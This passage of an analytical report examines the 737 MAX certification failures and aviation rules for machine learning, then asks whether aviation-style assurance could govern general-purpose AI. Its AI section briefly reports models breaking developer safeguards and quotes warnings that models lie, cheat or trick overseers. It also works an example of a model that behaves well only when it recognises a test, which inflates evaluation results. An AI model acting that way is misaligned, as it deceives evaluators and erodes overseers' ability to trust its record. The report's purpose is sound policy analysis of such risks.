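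| Pilots would recognise a stabilizer moving by itself | One crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the other never did |
| The cutout switches were available but not necessary | Only the switches ended the activations on the first flight |
| Repeated activations were no worse than one | Incomplete corrections added up until the crew lost control |

KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the crash. One sensor failure in that time is well within the limit for a major condition, the grade Boeing had chosen. That grade was wrong because the result was catastrophic, and the limit for a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times lower. A single crash gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, but even the lowest plausible rate, about one failure in 20 million hours, is 50 times that limit.

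### The months between the crashes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes |
| 5 November 2018 | The FAA's preliminary risk assessment finds that it must act urgently |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency airworthiness directive |
| December 2018 | A further FAA assessment estimates about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix |
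| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA allows the MAX to return to service |

According to the FAA (2020), the directive of 7 November was an interim measure. It required crews to use a revised version of the existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself, and the FAA told Boeing to fix the software. Until Boeing did so, MCAS kept its full authority.

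The FAA was considering how much risk the fleet would face before the new software was ready, which makes its decision look less reckless than the estimate of 15 crashes does. If, for illustration, the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 5,000 aircraft flying for 40 years, there would be one crash in about 13,000 aircraft-years. A fleet of 350 aircraft would then have less than a 1% chance of a crash in four months. On that reasoning, waiting several months for new software could seem acceptable.

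The second crash came 132 days after the first. This may have been very bad luck, but more likely the FAA had underestimated the remaining risk. It had assumed that about 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly after the directive. The same assumption about pilots that had made the original hazard rating too mild also lowered this estimate.

Earlier experience gave reason to doubt that new instructions would be enough. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA required pilots to put on oxygen masks as soon as the cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector later watched an airline crew fail to do this during a real warning. The Joint Authorities Technical Review used this example to argue for briefing pilots before flights when safety depends on a new procedure. It also suggested that the FAA accept much less risk after a fatal crash than when someone finds a fault before anyone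 has died.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The captain's control column shook, and MCAS pushed the nose down after the flaps were retracted. The pilots recognised that the stabilizer was the problem and used the cutout switches, as the directive required.

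But the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying fast, with the engines still at take-off power. With the electric motor off, the pilots had to move the stabilizer by turning a cockpit wheel by hand, and they could not move it enough. They eventually turned the electric system back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

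The forces needed to turn the wheel increase with speed and with how far the stabilizer is out of position. When members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator, they found that it did not reproduce these forces. MAX training did not specifically teach pilots how speed affects them. A crew could therefore turn off MCAS correctly and still be unable to recover.

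US and French investigators later criticised the Ethiopian final report for giving too little attention to the crew's performance, including how fast they flew. The trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But as on Flight 610, the crew faced a false stall warning and misleading instruments at low altitude, and certification had not tested whether ordinary crews could cope with all of this at once.

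### Grounding and redesign

China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes.

The FAA kept the review of all MCAS changes for its own staff instead of using Boeing's designees. More than 40 employees spent over 60,000 hours on it. They required changes that reduced the authority of MCAS and its dependence on pilots:

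- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, so a single bad reading should not trigger it.
- It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It must stop while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.
- The two flight control computers check each other's stabilizer commands and shut down faulty ones.
- All MAX aircraft alert the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree.

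Boeing also revised eight emergency procedures and proposed new training. The original design had treated a quick pilot response as sufficient protection. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure.

Both sensors were already on the aircraft, so the engineers could have compared their readings from the start. A fault tree or a more severe hazard rating might have led them to do so.

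### Did the software fail?

Levy and Perl claim that no recorded commercial crash resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178. In a narrow sense, the MAX crashes are consistent with that claim, because MCAS moved the stabilizer when its sensor showed a steep angle of attack, as its requirements specified. The developers could trace the code to the requirements, test every condition and meet every DO-178 objective without asking whether one sensor was enough. Grading the software at level A would have meant stricter checks against the same mistaken requirements.

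The MAX's display software also did not match its certified design. The design included an alert on every aircraft for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the mismatch before the MAX entered service. Boeing discovered it soon afterwards, decided it was not a safety problem, and postponed the correction until the next display update.

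KNKT found that the missing alert made the fault harder for pilots and mechanics to diagnose. If the alert had appeared, the crew on the flight before the crash would probably have reported it, and the resulting maintenance check should have revealed the bad sensor. The alert's absence did not cause MCAS to activate, so the claim about DO-178 can still stand if it covers only failures that were the main cause of a crash. But the missing alert resulted from a software error that got through certification, and it contributed to a fatal crash.

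### A lapse or a weakness in the system?

Defenders of the certification system can argue that the rules were sound and Boeing failed to apply them. If Boeing had rated the severity of an MCAS failure correctly, the rules would have barred the system from relying on a single sensor. Boeing also departed from its own design instructions, under which engineers should try to remove a hazard before relying on pilots to handle it. An advisory committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and that treating the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. The wider safety record supports this view. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review finished its work, US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years.

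But several of the mistakes followed accepted practice. The assumptions about pilots came from FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for its other aircraft too. Boeing and the FAA followed the rule on changed aircraft, which directed their attention away from the sensors. Some Boeing engineers told the Joint Authorities Technical Review that their work was to meet individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them. The redesign uncovered another rare fault in the flight control computers that could have moved the stabilizer and required a timely response from the pilots. This suggests that the original assessment relied too much on the crew in other places besides MCAS.

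The role of company designees is harder to establish. FAA interviews had found undue pressure on them, and Boeing's internal rules made it harder for them to speak directly to FAA specialists. But an FAA engineer who reviewed the same documents would also have read about the weaker version of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive use of designees does not by itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. Here the FAA had too few experienced engineers and too little information to check the designees' work.

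Commercial pressure is the simplest explanation for why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. The final House report listed production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among its five main factors, according to JURIST. It also found that Boeing had dismissed or poorly addressed internal safety concerns about MCAS, as AirInsight (2020) reports. Although the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, its criticism of FAA oversight matches that of the international reviewers and KNKT. It is much harder to show that the pressure changed any particular technical decision.

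The evidence favours the second reading. Boeing made serious mistakes, but the certification system also relied on outdated assumptions about pilots, applied narrow rules to changed aircraft and left the regulator without a full view of the design. The MAX meets all three conditions set out at the start as evidence against the claim about aviation. MCAS gained authority while its safety assessment still described the weaker version, the assessment relied on an untested reaction time, and MCAS kept its full authority after the first crash until a second crash killed more people.

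### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several provisions address specific failures in the MAX programme:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots behind critical design features before it lets company designees make findings on them.
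- The FAA approves individual designees and assigns its own safety advisers to them, and companies may not interfere with their work.
- Manufacturers must have a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing risks across the company.

The requirement to disclose automatic systems is the most direct response to MCAS, because a manufacturer can no longer treat such a system as a background detail that the FAA does not need to understand. But the requirement still relies on the manufacturer to describe the final version accurately, since FAA engineers cannot check a change that nobody reports.

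Putting the law into practice has been slow. The FAA issued its rule on safety management systems in 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply, so this part was not yet fully in force in 2026. The FAA also updated its general safety assessment rule in August 2024, almost five years after the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged it to do so quickly.

Congress also softened one of its own requirements. The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without modern crew alerting systems after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing added other safety improvements to the MAX fleet. These included another source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Both address problems the two crews had faced, but the exemption let Boeing keep the older alerting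 system.

In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised the management of its designees, which reduced but did not eliminate opportunities for retaliation against them. A few weeks before the report, a plug filling an unused door opening had come off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing error unrelated to automation, but the accident led the FAA to limit Boeing's production and increase inspections.

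In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built MAX aircraft, a task the FAA had done itself since 2019. Boeing and FAA inspectors would alternate weeks so that the FAA could continue to compare their work.

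## What aviation regulators allow machine learning to do

MCAS did what its written requirements specified, so investigators could find the mistake by reading them. They would have much less to read for a neural network. Engineers write down what the network should achieve, but its behavior depends on thousands of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts to fit examples. Regulators in the United States and Europe have therefore had to decide what evidence could replace the usual checks, and how much machine learning to allow in the meantime.

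### Why the usual checks fail

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that machine learning breaks the links between requirements and code that DO-178C expects. Nobody can derive the weights from a requirement, or show that the weights together satisfy it. A developer can tell a reviewer why a line of ordinary code is there, but can't usefully explain a single weight.

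Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise doesn't help either, because full coverage would reveal almost nothing about mistakes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input uses every part of a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

Zietsman blames the breakdown on AI systems being non-deterministic, so that the same input can produce different outputs. That is true of language models that choose their words partly at random. But a network with fixed weights need not do this, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which inputs lead to a wrong answer. Ordinary software can contain hidden mistakes too, but reviewers can remove many of them by checking the software against detailed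 requirements.

Running a trained network is simple arithmetic, so engineers can still use DO-178C to check that the aircraft's computer does it correctly. This shows that the aircraft runs the network its developers trained, but not that the network gives the right answers.

### The evidence regulators want instead

Developers start by defining the **operational design domain**, the conditions in which a system may be used. For a network that helps pilots avoid other aircraft, these could be ranges of distance, direction and speed. Some researchers also include the weather and the pilot's reaction time. The domain partly replaces the detailed requirements used for ordinary software, because it determines which situations the network must handle correctly.

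The data must then cover that domain. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to set standards for the completeness and accuracy of their data, test the network on data they did not use for training, and record how they produced each version. With those records, investigators could trace a fault back to the data. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health but works better for some ethnic groups than for others, which would be both unsafe and unfair.

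EASA also wants developers to put a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs. This may be the hardest demand to satisfy. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that EASA itself accepts that the limits statistical theory can provide are usually too loose for large networks. Testing can establish only a modest limit, by the rule of three, and only if the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in service.

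Both regulators want developers to freeze the network after training. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. If a network changed in flight, the regulator's approval would apply to a version that no longer existed. A manufacturer may train a new version on data collected from flights, but it must then show that the new version is safe. The FAA acknowledges that this requirement limits how often manufacturers can update their systems. The A320's faulty software update shows why the requirement matters even for conventional programs.

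A further safeguard is a **runtime monitor**, which checks a system's output during flight and switches to a backup if the output goes beyond a set limit. A monitor could also check whether the aircraft is still inside its operational design domain. Garmin's emergency Autoland relied on an instruction in the flight manual for this. The FAA is still studying how far it can rely on such monitors, including whether the designers built the check correctly, how confident they can be in the backup, and why they don't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. Designers can answer the last question only by pointing to a drawback of the backup that is unrelated to safety, such as higher memory use.

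### Neural networks for collision avoidance

In the best-developed example, the reason for using a neural network is to save memory. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its successor, ACAS X, uses tables in which engineers have calculated a score for each possible instruction in each situation, and it picks the instruction with the highest score. The FAA cites ACAS X as an existing use of machine learning, but the tables do not need a neural network. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a horizontal table cut down by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 GB. One current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

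Researchers have therefore trained small networks to reproduce the tables. A wrong answer could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft. Mathematical proof can establish some properties of a small network, but with one well-known proof method the computing cost grows exponentially with the network's size. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, used a "safety net" instead. They worked with simplified, publicly available versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents:

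1. The tables give the correct advice for a grid of situations, such as every combination of 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings. The researchers trained the networks on every point in the grid.
2. They compared each network's answer with the table at every point. Wherever the network was wrong, they stored that point and the correct advice in a list.
3. In use, the computer rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the list. If it finds the point, it gives the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network.

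The researchers tested the networks on the data used to train them. This would normally be a serious mistake, but here the table contains every answer the networks have to learn, so the grid has no unseen cases.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
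| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the list of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Plain list with one byte per grid point | About 2 MiB | About 35 MiB |

The method guarantees that the combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list of corrections longer. The system produces its advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, and ACAS X needs advice only about once per second.

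The guarantee does not cover the space between grid points. If the 41 directions are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, and rounding to the nearest one could change the advice near where the table switches from "left" to "right". The original system avoids this by blending the scores of neighbouring points. An earlier safety net had a proof of agreement throughout small regions instead of at single points, but only for aircraft flying at fixed speeds at the moment of closest approach.

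The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, so if the table gives bad advice in some situation, the safety net will repeat it.

The reduction in memory is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table from a fuller version of ACAS X. That table needs at least 4 GiB, and they report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for turns and slightly more than one for climbs and descents. As the bottom row shows, storing the correct instruction for each point of the simplified grids would take less space than the safety nets and give the same advice. A more compact list of corrections would shrink the larger safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the list of instructions could also be packed more tightly.

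The real ACAS X tables are much larger. At a similar spacing, each network in the version for drones would have to learn about 1.2 billion situations, so storing even one byte per situation would take more than a gigabyte per network. Compression would be valuable at that scale, but Christensen and colleagues did not test how many corrections the networks would need. They describe their work as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of the size of a certified system.

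A safety net also needs a complete list of correct answers. No such list exists for tasks like finding a runway in camera images, which engineers cannot easily solve by conventional means. The method therefore works best where a neural network is useful but not necessary.

### Rules first in Europe, projects first in the United States

EASA began with general principles. EASA (2026) sorts AI in aviation into four levels according to its relationship with the people who use it:

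| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

EASA has set out its expectations in a series of concept papers, which are guidance, not law. The 2024 edition covered levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition in June, adding level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA's first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. It is narrower than the June draft. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers levels 1 and 2 and systems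 that learn from data. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

Level 2 would count as delegation. It depends on the person overseeing the system, and studies of pilots give good reason to doubt that people do this reliably. EASA asks regulators to check whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

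The FAA started with individual projects. For each one, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper, and the FAA plans to write general guidance once it has seen enough of them. It expects its existing rules, which require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards, to be adequate for frozen networks. In its roadmap, the FAA also planned a policy of asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early and of getting directly involved in these projects because they are new. If the FAA follows this plan, it should be harder for a company to leave the regulator with an outdated description of a system, as Boeing did with MCAS.

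EASA places great weight on how developers choose their data and train the network. The FAA worries that a focus on process could distract from the finished product, and wants evidence about the deployed network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The two approaches complement each other, because a careful process can still produce a bad network, and good test results may mean little if the developers chose the test data badly.

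SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe) that both regulators could accept. Their committee dates from 2019. In August 2025, they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The European working group's web page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in 2027.

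Without a shared standard, manufacturers may have to prove the same system safe twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in easier approval, but duplicate work does add cost. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to align their approval procedures for new technology.

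### What regulators have accepted so far

The clearest US example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Its software is level D, the lowest level for software whose failure can affect safety. Collins described the network, its training data, its operational design domain and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how the company could show compliance. That approval settles what evidence is needed but does not approve every product that uses the network. Cofer, one of the three engineers who describe the project as a success, works for Collins.

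In Europe, companies can apply before the new rules are ready, under conditions that EASA writes for each project. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year. In its September 2026 summary, EASA said the industry was exploring AI in aircraft and named no approved product.

The main limit on machine learning is how serious the effects of its failure could be. EASA will initially refuse systems in which the learned part is level A or B, the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for the higher ones. Luettig and colleagues considered using their lamp recognition system for cabin lighting and emergency lighting. Under these limits, the first use could qualify but the second could not. A collision-avoidance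 network would also be excluded if regulators decided that its wrong advice could be hazardous or catastrophic, even if it had a safety net that always agrees with the table.

None of the projects in these documents involves a network that moves an airliner's flight controls without the pilot's agreement, a model that continues to learn in flight, or a language model in charge of an aircraft. The FAA discusses language models mainly as tools for developing and checking aircraft, and warns that they can invent information. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association goes further and considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how it makes decisions.

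This is close to what the claim about aviation predicts. Engineers have working systems, and regulators are holding back the most dangerous uses because nobody has agreed on what evidence would be enough. In 2024 the FAA thought that shared methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, so the restriction may soon be seriously tested for the first time.

The FAA plans to gain experience first with less critical systems and with small drones, where level D may be enough even for software that could cause a loss of control. This experience should teach engineers which kinds of evidence are useful and how networks fail. It cannot show that a network is reliable enough for the most critical functions, because one network's good record of advising on cruising altitudes is almost no evidence of how a different network would perform a more dangerous job.

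## Whether the aviation record applies to general-purpose AI

Aviation regulators can approve learned systems one function at a time, but general-purpose AI has no single function. The same model drafts letters, edits a company's files and answers medical questions.

Aviation's record depended on several conditions besides caution. The automatic systems had bounded functions, and people could see their failures, count them and grade them by harm. Designs changed slowly enough for experience with one aircraft to carry over to the next. Regulators could refuse or withdraw approval. When a system failed, there was usually a fallback that worked in time. Manufacturers suffered when their products failed, and they learned from the failures. Aviation has not always met these conditions, as in the case of the 737 MAX, and some AI systems meet several of them.

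### A bounded function

An automatic landing system has one job, so engineers could grade each of its possible failures by the harm it might do. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model as a whole, because the harm from a mistake depends on what the model is used for. For example, an invented number could kill someone if it is a drug dosage, but is only a nuisance in a school essay.

The model is also only part of the system that acts. *Beyond Training* describes how companies improve a trained model's results by letting it attempt a problem many times or by connecting it to tools and memory. In one example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that produces many answers and combines them. Regulators decide which models deserve extra scrutiny partly by counting training operations, and the second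 model would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

Boeing gave MCAS more authority by raising its limit after most of the safety work was done. An AI model can gain authority without its developer changing anything, for example when a customer connects it to a payment system.

Regulators could avoid much of this problem by certifying individual applications. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. A statistical test then estimates the system's highest likely failure rate within that range. The test makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It then fits a curve to these scores to estimate the probability that a wrong answer would outscore the right one. On collision-avoidance networks small enough for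 exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true figures and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

The method assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, after an adjustment if necessary, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this is not true in every domain. A claim of one failure in a billion would also depend on the far end of the curve, where there are the fewest samples. The test does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs unlike those the testers sampled.

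Certifying applications appeals to some people who are wary of new regulation. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to govern AI through existing laws in each industry. This is close to what the FAA does when it approves flight computers as part of an aircraft rather than approving computers in general. A customer-service agent that can change bookings and pay refunds up to a fixed sum could have a hazard assessment much like an autopilot's. But such limits remove much of a general-purpose agent's appeal, which is that people can give it jobs nobody planned for.

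### Failures that people can see, count and grade

Airliner crashes don't go unnoticed, and the industry knows how many flights airlines made that year. An AI system's mistake may be a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks. The sepsis tool's errors were similarly hard to see, because a patient whose sepsis it missed looked the same as a healthy patient until they got worse.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a series of scandals in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke safeguards their developers had set. These 2026 agent incidents show that such failures happen, but nobody could calculate how often, because outsiders know neither how many tasks the models performed nor how many similar events went unnoticed.

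After the November elections, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reported that Democratic committee leaders in the House had asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. That was a request, whereas the law requires US airlines to report certain equipment failures.

Test results have similar gaps. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely gives the exact test conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

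Even careful measurements support only modest claims about an agent's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. An agent that succeeds all five times could still have a true failure rate on that task of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Their 165 general-assistant questions make 825 attempts. By the rule of three, a perfect score on all of them would at best put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 275. For the 26 customer-service cases, the limit would be about one in 43. The study compares models well, as it was designed to, but its results could not justify certifying an agent for work in which one serious error in 10,000 tasks is too many.

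Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time when testers changed the form of a request but not its meaning. A model could therefore pass a safety test in one wording and fail it in another.

A gyroscope behaves the same on a test bench as in flight, but a model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. According to Common Dreams, industry employees have warned that the newest models are learning to trick the people overseeing them. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, who wrote that current systems "appear to occasionally lie or cheat, even when they know better". These are judgments by people close to the work rather than measurements.

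A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the evidence from them. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Of 30,000 trials without an error, only 3,000 would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The testers would believe they had shown an error rate below one in 10,000 when they had only shown that it was below one in 1,000, and they could not tell which 3,000 trials counted.

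### Designs that last long enough to learn from

Airliner generations are 10 or 20 years apart, but Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released across the industry within about two and a half years. Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up.

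Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and its surrounding software, and people start using it differently. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Aviation regulators avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to freeze a network after training.

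#### How many error-free tasks are enough

The rule of three shows how much evidence a reliability claim would need. The last column assumes that a person takes five minutes to check each result for a harmful error.

| Rate of harmful errors to rule out | Error-free tasks at 95% confidence | At 99% | Checking time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 2,500 hours, or about 1.4 working years |
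| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years |

A single harmful error during testing would raise the number of tasks needed for 95% confidence to 47,000 for the one-in-10,000 claim and to 4.7 million for the one-in-a-million claim. A service that performs a million tasks a day could still make up to 100 harmful errors a day at a rate of one in 10,000, and up to one a day at a rate of one in a million.

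Suppose the developer replaces the model every four months. About 100 reviewers working every day could check 10,000 tasks a day. They would finish the one-in-10,000 test in three days, so the developer could still test that claim for each release. The one-in-a-million test would take 300 days, and by then the developer would have replaced the model twice.

The old model's record could still help if assessors had good reason to think that the new model was no worse. Suppose the old model completed 10 million tasks without a harmful error, and assessors are 90% sure that its successor is at least as reliable. That leaves a 10% chance that they are wrong. If they are, and the successor makes a harmful error once in 1,000 tasks, the overall risk is about 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000 per task, which is 100 times too high for a one-in-a-million claim. The assessors' confidence would still greatly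 reduce the testing needed. Under conservative Bayesian inference, about 41,000 error-free tasks by the new model would bring the risk from their being wrong down to one in a million, compared with the 3 million tasks needed without that confidence.

A developer would need evidence for the 90% figure, and could get it by counting how often its past updates made the model less reliable. About 30 updates in a row without a setback would support a claim that fewer than one in ten updates causes one, but at three updates a year, this would take ten years. The record would also be useful only if future updates resembled past ones, and even the A320's flight computers received a faulty update after decades of service.

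### Can AI gather evidence faster than aircraft did?

Supporters of a quicker route can fairly reply that software can accumulate trials faster than any aircraft could. A service that handles a million tasks a day would complete 3 million in three days, and in 39 days it would match the number of flights the world's airlines made in 2025. Developers can also run an old and a new model on the same stored tasks, or give the new one to a few users first. A large service could therefore test a claim of one harmful error in a million tasks, whereas an aircraft manufacturer could never fly enough hours to test a claim of one in a billion.

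Certifying single applications strengthens this argument. A bank could choose one version of a model for one job, limit what it can do and keep it unchanged for several years. Evidence would then build up for the same system doing the same work, as it did for the Trident's landing equipment.

A large number of trials is weaker evidence of safety if errors go unnoticed. If users recognise and report only one harmful error in ten, three million tasks without a report would support a claimed rate of one harmful error in 100,000 tasks, rather than one in a million. Developers could correct for this by having experts check a random sample of tasks, but the size of that sample would then limit the evidence.

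The tasks also change, because people give a system harder work as it improves. If 1% of a service's tasks become a new type on which the model makes a harmful error once in 1,000 attempts, those tasks add an average of one harmful error per 100,000 tasks overall. The Sizewell B reactor test had a simpler version of this problem, because its test cases did not match real demands.

Identical copies can also fail together. A test of three million tasks in three days samples only three days of outside conditions. If something that confuses the model happens about once a year, such as an unusual change in the news or in a widely used website, there is a 99% chance that a three-day test will miss it. Ruling out such yearly events at 95% confidence would take about three years of service without a failure, however many tasks the model performed each day. When the event came, it would affect every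 copy at once, whereas people doing the same work would make different mistakes at different times, and some would notice something was wrong. An attacker who discovers how to make one copy misbehave can often use the same trick on the others, and trials with ordinary users reveal almost nothing about that risk.

### A body that can refuse

In the United States, no airliner enters service without a type certificate. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks AI developers to submit their most advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day review. According to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, the National Security Agency leads the programme, which tests what the models could do in cyberattacks. Officials had considered a compulsory system like the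 one for medicines.

Outside testers work on similar terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies decide for each release whether to give them access to the model, under confidentiality agreements. It also argues that expertise in testing these models has become concentrated in private companies.

MCAS shows that a regulator needs more than the legal power to refuse certification. The FAA could have withheld the MAX's certificate, but its specialists may not have known about the final design. An AI regulator would have even more trouble keeping up if the system it oversaw could change every few weeks.

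### A fallback that works in time

Aviation's fallback procedures were tested on a large scale in November 2026, when bad data flooded the FAA's network and the agency ordered the longest nationwide ground stop since 2001. *Look to the Skies*, an essay on what AI governance could learn from aviation, reports that more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours. Some commentators blamed a new AI tool for planning traffic, but the transportation secretary blamed maintenance on an old telecommunications line. Whatever the cause, controllers had a procedure for clearing the sky and used it, although the disruption affected as many as 1.5 million passengers.

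AI agents usually rely on a person as the fallback. Studies of pilots show that this can work poorly even with trained professionals. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent do interrupt it more often than new users, which suggests that they are still watching. But an agent can delete a file or send a message before anyone reads what it plans to do.

Some applications have a good fallback. A company can let an agent read data but not change it, as some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* do, or log its changes so that people can undo them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version from everybody at once, faster than airlines could repair thousands of A320s. It cannot withdraw models that people have copied onto their own computers, and *Beyond Training* predicts that more capable models will fit on ordinary hardware.

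### Makers who suffer from failures and learn from them

After the second MAX crash, the United States kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Regulators and investigators forced Boeing to explain what had happened, and other manufacturers could read the findings. Pilots have an even more direct interest in safety because they are on board.

AI developers also lose customers and damage their reputations when their products fail, but much of the harm can fall on people who never chose the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to the commercial pressure on Anthropic, which was preparing to go public while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Amodei also writes that a race driven by commercial incentives can make the risks worse.

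Developers do sometimes delay their work for safety. Amodei says Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. This suggests that the company is responding to what it has learned, although the company itself decided how long to wait. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. That would bring developers' incentives closer to those in aviation.

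### What the proposals would supply

#### Amodei's aviation-style agency

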